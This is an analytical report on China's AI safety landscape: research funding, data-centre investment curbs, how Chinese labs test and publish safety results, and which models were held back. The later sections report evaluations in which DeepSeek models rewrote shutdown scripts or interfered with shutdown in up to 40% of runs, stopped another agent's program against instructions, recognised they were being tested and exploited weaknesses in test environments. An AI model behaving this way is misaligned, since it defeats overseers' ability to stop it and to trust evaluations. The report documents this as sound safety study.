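Published research gives a better idea of scale than budgets do. Concordia AI counted frontier AI safety papers to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It found an average of nearly 15 a month in the six months before its May 2024 report, up from 6 a month in the seven months before that. Concordia counted only work on frontier models, mainly large general-purpose ones and AI for science, which excluded many safety papers that used smaller models.

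The survey identified 11 main research groups, most of them in universities in Beijing and Shanghai. A group qualified if at least one senior researcher had guided three or more of the papers. Concordia AI had listed 13 groups the previous October, but it had since tightened its criteria, and it found that more groups were taking an interest in safety. Good scientists were choosing to work on the subject. Eight of the 11 groups had a leading researcher who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or whose citations ranked in the top 2% of the field.

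Some of their work bears directly on loss of control. Researchers at Tianjin University built tests for self-awareness, power-seeking and cooperation with other AI systems. A team at Peking University studied how a weaker system might correct a stronger one, which would matter if people ever had to supervise models more capable than themselves. However, the count also includes deepfake detection and watermarks for AI-generated text, and the survey found relatively little research on interpretability.

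A paper count is also a poor measure of state support, because the 11 groups included ByteDance's Responsible AI team and Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. The figures are two and a half years old, and the field has probably grown a good deal since. They still show that Chinese safety research began to expand before the Party called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, so the scientists were not simply responding to that call.

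### A rough ratio

The paper count can be used to estimate a ratio. The numerator is the cost of 15 papers a month, or 180 a year, assuming each costs between 300,000 and 1.5 million yuan in salaries, computing power and overheads. A standard grant from the National Natural Science Foundation is worth about 500,000 yuan over four years and often supports several papers, so the lower figure is not unreasonably low. But universities pay most salaries separately from the grant, and experiments on large models can be expensive.

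Safety's share is calculated against the national AI fund's 60 billion yuan, spread over five to ten years. This makes the share look larger than it is, because the total leaves out money from the chip fund, banks and cities.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers a year | 180 | 180 |
| Cost of each paper | 300,000 yuan | 1.5 million yuan |
| Safety research a year | 54 million yuan | 270 million yuan |
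| AI fund's investment a year | 12 billion yuan | 6 billion yuan |
| Safety research as a share of the fund's investment | 0.45% | 4.5% |

The cost per paper is an assumption, and it accounts for at least half of the tenfold range on a logarithmic scale. The numerator omits safety testing that never becomes a paper and includes research that companies paid for. If the number of papers has tripled since 2024, the range becomes roughly 1.4% to 13.5%. Using the whole chip fund, about 34 billion yuan a year, as the denominator lowers the original range to between 0.2% and 0.8%.

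In an October 2023 statement, the Chinese experts Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi joined Western scientists in calling on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund independent safety research in at least the same proportion. Even the tripled estimate falls well short of a third, although the comparison is rough because the AI fund buys shares in companies and does not pay for research directly.

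Officials may be concerned even if safety receives a low share of state AI money. The state could restrain a laboratory by ordering it to delay a release, which would cost the government almost nothing. Extra money might also achieve little at first if there are too few trained safety researchers to use it. But to have good reasons for such an order, the government would need people who could tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and those people need salaries and computing power.

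### Britain and the United States

Other governments also spend little on safety compared with capability. The United States is the closest parallel because it too has subsidised chips heavily. Congress provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories in 2022. In 2024 it set aside up to $10 million for the new American AI safety institute, which is about 0.1% of one year's chip money if the grants are spread over five years. The true share is higher because this leaves out research grants from other American agencies, but China still doesn't look unusually careless by comparison.

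American support has also been unreliable. Singer and colleagues note that the United States promised $11 million to an international network of safety institutes and assigned $3.8 million of it to the US Agency for International Development. They add that the Trump administration then largely dismantled the agency. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept many of its core functions.

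Britain has funded AI safety much more generously. Its institute started with £50 million a year (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff. In 2025 the British government planned to spend up to £2 billion on public computing power by 2030, or up to about £400 million a year. The institute's original budget is about an eighth of that yearly amount. The share is high partly because Britain spends little on capability. It has no chip fund on the Chinese scale, and the companies whose models its institute tests are mostly American and raise their money elsewhere.

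An institute the size of Britain's would cost Beijing about 460 million yuan a year at June 2026 exchange rates. The national AI fund put more than twice that into DeepSeek the same month, so a shortage of money cannot explain why China's association had no visible budget of its own.

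## Is Beijing slowing AI investment for economic reasons?

Beijing is trying, for economic reasons, to slow some AI investment, mainly in data centres that local governments build without having customers for them. It is not trying to slow the whole sector, and spending on computing power is still rising quickly. These curbs are unlikely to do the leading laboratories much harm and may even help them.

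Chinese officials use the term involution (内卷, *neijuan*) for competition so crowded that everyone spends more and works harder for falling returns. Electric cars are the usual example. In AI, officials worry about duplicated projects, idle chips, price wars and local debt, and they would worry about these even if they thought AI was perfectly safe.

### The warnings

As early as April 2024, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024), Shan Zhiguang, a director at the government's State Information Centre, said that many places were building data centres to suit suppliers' sales plans rather than market demand. He thought this might create a glut.

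In July 2025, Xi Jinping complained that officials kept proposing the same projects: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles (mostly electric cars). He was speaking at a two-day conference on urban policy in Beijing, which Engadget's *Xi Jinping warns against China's overinvestment in EVs and AI* identifies as the Central Urban Work Conference. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). *People's Daily* put the question on its front page.

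The NDRC, China's economic planner, followed within weeks, promising on 1 August to rein in wasteful investment and spell out what local governments may do to attract companies, according to Caixin's *China Acts to Stamp Out 'Involution' and Unfair Competition* (2025). That October, officials issued a notice against price wars in all industries. Under the notice, regulators calculate an industry's average costs and warn companies they suspect of unfair pricing, according to China Daily.

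The NDRC then turned to humanoid robots. In November 2025 its spokeswoman, Li Chao, warned of a bubble because more than 150 companies were making very similar machines, but she promised faster research and more places to train and test robots, according to Bloomberg's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025). Shares in UBTech, an industry leader that could benefit if weaker rivals closed, rose by more than 4% the next day. The warning did not quickly reduce the number of companies. More than 200 robotics companies exhibited at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, where people told Asia Society's Alvin Wang Graylin that the sector was in an involution phase and that they expected consolidation within one to two years.

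### How much computing power is idle?

Companies use only 36.8% of China's AI computing capacity, according to the figure that Chinese commentators quote most. *让500座智算中心"好用又赚钱"* (Guo Jin, 2026), a commentary for Yicai, applies it to the 500 or so AI data centres that China had built by June 2026. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) traces it to CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, which counted about 3.8 billion chip-hours supplied in 2025 and 1.4 billion used. A research institute at the server maker Inspur puts average use at about 30%.

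These estimates are sound enough to show a real problem, but they don't show that two thirds of China's AI chips are idle. About 430,000 chips running continuously would supply 3.8 billion chip-hours in a year. 赛格大道 puts Chinese demand for domestic AI chips alone at more than 4.2 million, so CAICT probably left out many of the chips that large companies run for themselves.

"Idle" can also mean an empty rack or a working but underused server. Guo separates the two for the largest centres and finds big differences by size.

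| Size of centre | How much customers use it | Finances |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips or more | Over 70% of racks filled, but servers only 25–40% busy | Investors need six to eight years to recover their money |
| Around 1,000 chips, leading projects | 60–85% | Very profitable |
| Around 1,000 chips, most state-funded or western projects | 25–45% | Long-term losses |
| Under 500 chips | No figure given | Price wars; most lose money |

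How much a data centre is used also depends on its chips. Centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are nearly full, while most of those with lesser-known brands stand idle, partly because those brands lack the software customers need. Location also contributes to the idle capacity. By Guo's figures, western China has 33% of the country's AI computing capacity but only 11% of the demand. Data can take 100 milliseconds to travel from some regions to Shanghai, which is too slow for uses that need an answer within five milliseconds.

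So China has surplus computing power but too little of the kind AI needs. Guo estimates the shortage of high-end capacity at about 17%. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) mapped more than 1,000 data centres and found high vacancy alongside a shortage of capacity for AI. They too reject the popular belief that Chinese data centres are simply empty. Shan had a different worry in 2024, that demand was limited because nobody had yet built a popular enough application. Since then, use of Chinese language models has grown more than a thousandfold in two years, according to Wu (2026), in *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition*.

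### What Beijing has restricted

Tom's Hardware, using government procurement data that Reuters had reviewed, reported in 2025 that more than 100 data centre projects had been scrapped over 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. That is about six times the earlier yearly rate, but the figure counts projects rather than chips, so a cancelled county server room counts the same as a cancelled campus. The NDRC began a review of the sector, examined new projects more thoroughly and banned local authorities from funding small computing facilities. According to BTW Media, it also set minimum levels of use.

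The clearest new condition in 2026 is that data centres need customers in advance. The state-owned *Securities Times* reported in September that officials now approve data centres that already have orders and hand their operation to specialist companies. In July, Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) described rumours that the NDRC and the industry ministry were telling local governments which types of data centre they could build. No published rule confirms the rumours, but Chinese regulators often give instructions privately.

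Other limits concern electricity use, which grew 44% for internet data services in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 5.2% for China as a whole. New data centres must be planned together with renewable power, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026), and Dialogue Earth reports mandatory limits on their energy consumption. These rules may delay a data centre or make it more expensive, but they apply whether or not it is used for AI.

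Beijing can restrict investment much more tightly than it has in AI, as it has done with batteries. Since May 2026, it has not allowed companies to add factories for energy-storage batteries, even though world demand is rising. China Economic Review's *Beijing freezes plant approvals for energy-storage batteries* (2026) describes the freeze as "window guidance", the term for informal instructions from regulators. Nobody has reported a comparable freeze on AI data centres.

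Spending figures also show no general slowdown. Large data centre contracts rose by more than 18% in both number and value in the first seven months of 2026, according to 钛媒体's *今年前7个月数据中心亿元中标大单超158个，呈现八大趋势* (2026). Wu puts investment in AI computing over the first three quarters at 728.8 billion yuan (about $109 billion), but only 13.6% of the projects were operating and 71.6% were still in planning or preparation, so Beijing could still cancel many of them. Beijing is also drafting a plan for a national network of data centres worth about $295 billion over five years, according to Constantin's *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (2026).

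### Why local officials keep building

A year after Xi asked his question, the town of Shatian in Guangdong announced a 100 billion yuan computing park on a barren island. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) also describes a 5 billion yuan data centre in Jiashan, a little-known county next to Shanghai. Officials in the two places do not seem to have thought that Xi's question applied to them.

Local officials' superiors reward them for building data centres. Graylin reports that regional leaders are judged on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A data centre helps with most of these, at least on paper. 赛格大道 adds that local governments measure computing projects by the money invested, the racks installed and the theoretical processing power. Companies that rent chips care about the price per hour and whether the software works, so an official can meet every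 target for a computing project with a data centre that nobody wants to use.

Timing makes this worse because the investment counts as soon as construction begins, while Guo warns that even the largest centres run a very high risk of losses in their first two or three years. Guo compares the approach to property development, where a local government puts up the building and waits for tenants. According to 赛格大道, one computing park in western China filled less than 20% of the racks in a new facility designed for 100,000 domestic chips.

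Competition between cities also discourages mayors from cutting back. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 name AI in their new five-year plans. If a mayor turns down a project to save money, the company may take it and the tax revenue to another city. Mayors might all be better off if every city built less, but none gains much by cutting back first.

Beijing's own messages are mixed. In May 2026 a commentary in the state-run *Economic Daily* warned against rushing in and against "low-efficiency involution", but it also told poorer western regions to seize a rare opportunity and build up their computing industries faster. Officials can cite it to argue for or against building a data centre.

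Local taxpayers may end up paying for failed centres. *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Party school that trains senior officials, warned in November 2026 that such failures could leave local state companies with lasting debts and even cause financial risk. It blamed places that had rushed to buy an "entry ticket" to the industry before finding any customers.

### What this does to the leading laboratories

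Closing a county data centre does little direct harm to a frontier laboratory, because the two use different equipment. *Study Times* says that local state companies bought low-end and mid-range chips that can't keep up with the needs of large models, while the big internet companies bought advanced chips and run them at full capacity. Alibaba's chief executive has said that almost none of the cards in its cloud servers are idle.

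The curbs could help the laboratories if they redirect new chips, money and electricity. 赛格大道 estimates that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could produce about 2.6 million AI chips in a year, against demand for more than 4.2 million. If, for example, local governments would have bought 200,000 of those and left 70% idle, redirecting the 140,000 idle chips to companies that are short of them would supply enough for one very large training cluster. The real gain would probably be smaller, because many of the chips local governments buy are brands the laboratories don't want.

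Money is already moving towards larger projects. In September 2026 the Bank of China offered at least 300 billion yuan to finance 100 key AI data centres, according to *Securities Times*. If its loan officers lend only to projects with customers, more of the credit will go to data centres that serve companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and less to places like Shatian.

Central planning could unintentionally slow frontier AI development. The Daily Star's *China backseat driving risks sending AI off course* points out that the government spent billions on chosen chip companies, many of which went bust. It argues that too much planning could also squeeze out private newcomers such as DeepSeek, whose success nobody expected. Local support matters to young companies too, and Graylin says it includes office space, some computing power and access to city leaders. A laboratory might therefore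 never get started in a province that Beijing considers unsuitable for AI.

This is a reasonable worry about the next DeepSeek, but the leading companies have not visibly slowed. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the year before, according to Everlyn and colleagues. All three also spent more cash than they brought in, for the first time on record. They may therefore have to slow down for financial reasons before the NDRC makes them.

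### "Disorderly competition", read two ways

On 29 August 2025 Zhang Kailin, an NDRC official responsible for high technology, briefed reporters on the AI+ initiative. "We will resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach," he said, according to Fortune (2025).

Zhang may have used "disorderly competition" to express a safety concern, that laboratories were racing to release models they hadn't tested properly. Ding Xuexiang had used the same phrase in his "grey rhino" warning at Davos that January. If Zhang meant this, we would expect Chinese laboratories to have then trained more cautiously or released their models later.

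Zhang may have meant that provinces should stop copying one another for economic reasons. If so, there should be fewer small data centres and no new limit on what a laboratory may train. The rest of the briefing strongly favours this reading. Zhang said that each region should build on its own resources and industries, and the NDRC promised to help more private "dark horses" like DeepSeek. The South China Morning Post reported that the NDRC would also keep issuing vouchers for computing power. Fortune concluded that Beijing wanted a more calibrated approach without slowing overall progress.

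Zhang did not say which part of the industry needed moderation, so a reader who saw only that sentence could easily misread it. Other phrases are just as easy to misread. When *Securities Times* wrote that new computing projects had a "closed loop of risk control" (风控闭环), it meant the risk of losing money.

A year after Zhang's briefing, the industry ministry called for the "orderly deployment" (有序部署) of clusters of 10,000 chips, 100,000 chips and more, according to a *Securities Times* headline from September 2026. A laboratory needs clusters of that size to train a frontier model, so it is hard to read "orderly" here as a call for caution.

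## What do Chinese developers test and publish about loss of control?

Before autumn 2026, Chinese developers published very little about loss of control and not much about safety tests of any kind. They have since begun to publish more. In November, Tencent released a long system card (a developer's own report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests), and an outside group published a risk assessment that DeepSeek had commissioned. Outsiders still know little about what the companies test in private, or whether a bad result has ever changed a company's plans.

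Publication is at best a weak form of restraint. A laboratory that publishes a worrying result loses some staff time and perhaps some good publicity. It can still train and release models as before, though customers, rivals and regulators can then ask why it continued.

### Two promises

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, made the most demanding promise. In May 2024 it was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at an AI summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to assess the severe risks of their most capable models and to set thresholds above which those risks would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risk below the threshold. Each company promised to publish its thresholds and procedures in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

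Refusing to develop a model would be restraint in the full sense. But Zhipu, like some Western signatories, missed the Paris summit deadline for publishing a framework, so nobody outside the company could say what would make it stop developing a model. The commitments are voluntary, each company sets its own thresholds, and no inspector checks whether the company follows them.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body in which the state think tank CAICT plays a leading part. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier risks. This pledge covers far more of the industry than Zhipu's signature in Seoul did, but it is less demanding because it sets no thresholds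 and doesn't specify what a company must do when a test goes badly. A developer could test a model thoroughly, find something alarming and release the model anyway without breaking the pledge.

The alliance cannot punish its members. The state also relies a good deal on trust, according to Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law. In an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), she explained that Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, and depend mainly on researchers' "ethical conduct" and timely reports to the government.

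### What the SemiAnalysis count shows

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, has counted how often Chinese AI companies publish safety results. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which draws on a Reuters story, gives the main figures.

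Thirty-one releases, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model. Only nine, or 1.1% of all releases, had such a result at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably came with some statement about safety but no result that the researchers could match to the model.

The timing matters most for open weights, since a developer cannot recall them if a later test turns out badly. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg Opinion column, describes the 3.6% as releases "accompanied by" a safety report. That is too generous, since the researchers found no result at or before launch for 22 of the 31.

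The count leaves out private tests, so it cannot show how much the companies test. Any company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to test it for the regulator's 31 risks, so many of the 813 models must have had some testing. DeepSeek may do more. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an anonymous source who claims that the company tests new models for dangerous capabilities before release but doesn't mention it. One anonymous claim is weak evidence, but it is not implausible, because a Chinese company that published an alarming result would give an argument to foreign politicians who want to keep its models out.

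The percentages also depend on what counts as a release. The nine companies average about 95 releases each, so many of the 857 must be small models or minor updates. A company that published full results for its flagship and none for 20 smaller versions would score less than 5%. Still, nine results at or before launch in more than five years is low however releases are counted. A "safety result" can also concern hate speech or privacy, so the number of models with a published test for loss of control could be well below 31.

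### Yellow and red lines

The voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, gives developers a method of testing for loss of control. Testers consider where a model will run, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. They then compare the results with a red line, which marks an unacceptable level of risk, and a lower yellow line, which serves as an early warning.

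| Zone | Where the model stands | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Release it in the normal way and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Past the yellow line but not the red | Strengthen safeguards and control how people can use it |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

Unlike the industry alliance's pledge, the red zone sets a stopping point. But it depends on a developer choosing to run the tests and then stopping if its own results reach that point.

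Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the method to Chinese and foreign models. Several of the risks it tested are forms of active loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-replication (a model copying itself to other machines) and AI research that runs without human control. No model crossed a red line. Most stayed in the green zone for self-replication and deception, although some reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, reached the yellow zone. None reached the yellow zone for uncontrolled AI research. A February 2026 edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), examined self-replication again.

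The 2025 results were mildly reassuring, but companies have since replaced the tested models several times. The tester's position is also awkward. In Asia Society's August 2026 report, Paul Triolo points out that the Shanghai laboratory develops frontier models, receives government support, operates commercially and may judge its competitors. He also thinks its experience of training large models makes it good at testing them, because outsiders who can only send questions to a finished product miss much of what goes on inside. If China wanted an evaluator with no models of its own, it would have to find that expertise elsewhere.

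### Concordia's monitor and CAICT's grades

Concordia AI also runs a public platform that tracks the risks of frontier models, using standard benchmarks and red-teaming. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform a few weeks earlier, so some of the increase may come from changes in method.

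Chinese regulation may explain the split. Developers protect against misuse largely by training models to refuse certain requests and by filtering inputs and outputs. Chinese companies have done both for years because censorship rules require it, and they can extend the same methods to questions about weapons. Getting an agent to accept being switched off partway through a task is a different problem, and no compulsory Chinese test covers it.

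CAICT runs the longest-standing state programme of safety tests. In July 2025 it released grades for 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It rated two models high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable risk". ChinAI notes that most of CAICT's published results are anonymous, so customers usually cannot find out which model did badly. Anonymity presumably makes companies more willing to take part, but it removes much of the pressure to improve.

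These were mainly tests of models that write code. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the newsletter, had earlier concluded that CAICT's programme was narrowing to hallucinations, but he had missed the coding assessments and later corrected himself. CAICT's interest in frontier models was therefore steadier than its 2025 hallucination tests suggested. However, the coding tests were about security, and a model that writes secure code can still resist its operator.

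In another study, CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before it answers. They found that 6% of it touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new kind of content security risk. Safety researchers elsewhere read the same sort of text for a different purpose, looking for signs that a model is planning to deceive someone.

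For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register, planned the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. One of the tests measures how much of a programming job an AI system does by itself, which is at least relevant to human control. But companies that expect to do badly can choose not to register. The authorities began work on another benchmark for large models that summer, and Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, said its concerns include data leaks and hallucinations.

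### Tencent's 81 pages

Tencent launched its Hy4 model on 4 November 2026 and promised in its launch notice to publish the weights and system cards "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026). It released both on 20 November. According to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026), the card describes how Tencent evaluated the model's safety, what it found and which risks it knows about. The card is 81 pages long and includes independent evaluations of frontier risks. Thorbecke writes that no other major Chinese AI company had published such evaluations in this way before.

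A passing remark in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) suggests that Fangcun AI, a Beijing testing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, was one of the outside evaluators.

The card was late by SemiAnalysis's standard, because Hy4 had already been out for 16 days. But Tencent published the card with the weights, which was more important because people could read about the risks before they downloaded the model.

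The package also included the base model, which is the version before a developer trains it to follow instructions. Base models generally lack most of the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Test results for the finished Hy4 may therefore be a poor guide to what someone could do with the base version.

Loss of control does not seem to have been Tencent's main worry. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company named cybersecurity and biological safety as its focus in its press release and limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data. Both areas are mainly about what people might do with the model.

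When Tencent released a preview of Hy4, it proudly announced that the model had helped to develop itself, which safety researchers would count as a step towards losing control. Tencent said the model had proposed changes to training methods, data and evaluation frameworks, run the experiments and used the results in the next round. It called this "an early-stage recursive self-improvement loop". It said the model had also improved the system that runs it, increasing that system's output by 31.8%.

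Gains of that kind are ordinary engineering, and nothing in the announcement suggests that staff had lost track of what the model was doing. But the list includes evaluation frameworks. If a model helps write the tests its successor must pass, someone else should check those tests, which makes the outside evaluations in the system card more valuable.

### DeepSeek commissions an assessment

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess a version of its V4 Pro model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) sets out the terms. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and it could not review, revise or veto the findings.

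Those are good terms, and stricter than those of many audits of companies' accounts. Concordia AI still has some incentive to be lenient, since it would presumably like more commissions. Its testers also worked through DeepSeek's online interface, without looking inside the model, so they could describe its behavior but had less evidence to explain it.

The assessment covers five areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI compared DeepSeek's model with its April predecessor, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. In all five areas, DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best open and closed models. On loss of control, it had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over a long period.

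It was less compliant with shutdown. In tests without guardrails (protections an operator adds around a model), it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases. With guardrails, it did so in 12%.

Fangcun published its own results about a month before Concordia AI's report. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing power or special access. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters story from October, describes 34 evaluations of an agent running on V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek released that version on 17 October, and over the following week it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform for comparing and renting models.

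| Who tested, and who paid | Model | Condition | How often it interfered with its own shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI, paid by DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813 | No guardrails | 40% |
| Concordia AI, paid by DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813 | Guardrails on | 12% |
| Fangcun, without DeepSeek's support | V4.1 Flash-1017 | Warned that shutdown was imminent | 39% |
| Fangcun, without DeepSeek's support | V4.1 Flash-1017 | Told explicitly to allow shutdown | 2% |

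The 40% and 39% figures are probably close by coincidence, since the models and tests differ. But Concordia AI, which DeepSeek paid, found the same weakness as a group that DeepSeek did not pay. This is some evidence that the fee did not soften Concordia AI's report.

Fangcun's lower figure suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task and had no fixed objection to being switched off. In another long test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun's researchers wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". An operator can reduce the problem by telling the agent to accept shutdown, but may not think to do so. These cases are not loss of control in the strict sense, because people could still have cut off the model's access to a computer.

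The gap between 40% and 12% matters more for DeepSeek than for a company with closed models, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and anyone who downloads them gets the model without the guardrails of an online service. Concordia AI makes the same point about misuse. When its testers attacked the model's safeguards, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails improved resistance by 18 to 47 points, depending on the risk.

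DeepSeek may have ordered the assessment with European regulation in mind, though this is a guess based on the subjects it covers. "Systemic risk" is the European Union's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, and Concordia AI's five areas match the four that the EU's Code of Practice singles out, except that Concordia AI treats chemical and biological risks separately. The European AI Office had also picked Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on what outside evaluators should be qualified to do. If the guess is right, the assessment is not evidence that Chinese official concern changed DeepSeek's conduct.

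### Models that recognise a test

Both groups warned that DeepSeek's models often seemed to detect that they were being tested. Concordia AI saw this frequently on some standard benchmarks, including the one for resistance to shutdown, and advised caution with those results. Some of the results that matter most for loss of control are therefore among the least reliable in its assessment.

Chinese models have only recently become able to tell when someone is evaluating them. In June 2026 the research laboratory Neo Research found this ability in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

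It is hard to know which way this distorts the results. The 40% figure is too low if a model behaves better when it recognises a test than it would in real use, but it could be too high if the model concludes that the situation is invented and its actions have no consequences. In one of Neo Research's tests, V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Concordia AI checked its test records for such remarks, but this method can't detect a model's recognition of a test unless the model writes it down.

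Concordia AI also saw in the model some tendency to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. It found few exact shortcuts of this kind but thought the tendency deserved attention.

### Compliance, and what might change it

The new publications seem inconsistent with Asia Society's finding in August that the laboratories treat safety mainly as a matter of compliance. In the same report, Alvin Wang Graylin wrote that loss of control was "largely absent from lab priorities".

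The laboratories' view of artificial general intelligence helps to explain this. Graylin found that they define it as a system "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term aim among several. jacquesthibs has a similar impression, that Chinese companies are starting to take human-level AI seriously but not AI far beyond it. A company that expects to build systems that do human work will test whether they are accurate and polite, but it has less reason to test whether they could outwit the company.

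Individual researchers can be more interested in loss of control than their companies are. *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, published in the newsletter Lingua Sinica, mentions someone responsible for training AI agents who took some cues on safety from METR, an American organisation that tests what AI systems can do by themselves. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, recently said that recursive self-improvement would need international cooperation to be safe, according to Thorbecke. Thorbecke also reports that a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early, measurable signs of the abilities that could lead to loss of control.

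Graylin's account may already be slightly out of date, since the Tencent and DeepSeek documents appeared three months later. But the documents could also fit the account quite well. Graylin reports that a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from abroad, and foreign customers and regulators increasingly expect a safety report, which a company can treat as one more compliance document.

If the laboratories mostly do what they are required to do, a Chinese rule could change their conduct fairly quickly. Concordia AI and Fangcun have shown that Chinese testers can measure resistance to shutdown, though imperfectly. The regulator could add such a test to the filing process, much as Zhang and colleagues propose. Until it does, Tencent, which published 81 pages about Hy4, is free to publish nothing about its successor.

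## Have Chinese developers held back models or capabilities for safety?

Some Chinese developers have weakened, delayed or withheld models, mostly to prevent misuse. Loss of control is not the stated reason in any of the reported cases. However, on 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy under which it could refuse to publish a model's weights because people might lose control of the model. The document was gone from its website the next day, and press accounts of the policy don't name any model that DeepSeek has held back under it.

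| Developer | What it held back | Danger it had in mind | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data | Misuse | Some usefulness for security work |
| Moonshot | Some of the cyber ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Presumably misuse | Some usefulness for security work |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | The weights of GLM 5.3, which it released in stages | Unclear | Time |
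| Alibaba | The weights of its most powerful model | Unclear, and perhaps none | Probably little, since it can sell access |
| DeepSeek | Nothing yet | Four kinds of risk, including loss of control | Nothing yet |

No account of these cases mentions a government order.

### Less skill at hacking

Tencent limited Hy4's cybersecurity data to reduce the risk of misuse in cyberattacks and harmful biological research, according to Chang. Limiting cybersecurity data would do little to prevent harmful biological research, so Tencent presumably took other measures for that risk.

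Limiting the training data has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because it also makes the base model worse at hacking. Developers teach refusals late in training, so the base model, which Tencent also published, generally lacks them. Someone with the right data and enough computing power could still train the skill back in, so the limit makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out.

Thorbecke reports that Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but does not say how or by how much. Alibaba has also announced measures to weaken its advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha), says that Alibaba and Tencent both did this to reduce the risks of publishing weights.

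By cutting their models' cyber ability, these companies probably also gave up some of the defensive value that the *People's Daily* had praised in Chinese open models. Finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it.

The cuts could also make an AI agent easier to contain, because an agent would need hacking skills to break out of a test environment. But worry about runaway AI is unlikely to have caused them by itself. Tencent was advertising Hy4's part in its own development at about the same time, which a company preoccupied with losing control probably would not do.

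Official concern may have played some part, since the security minister, Chen Yixin, had ranked cyberattacks second on his list of AI risks. A Chinese company could guess how his ministry would react if criminals used the company's published weights to break into a Chinese bank. Official concern would then have changed what a laboratory trains, but the concern would be about attackers rather than losing control of AI.

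### A staged release and a closed model

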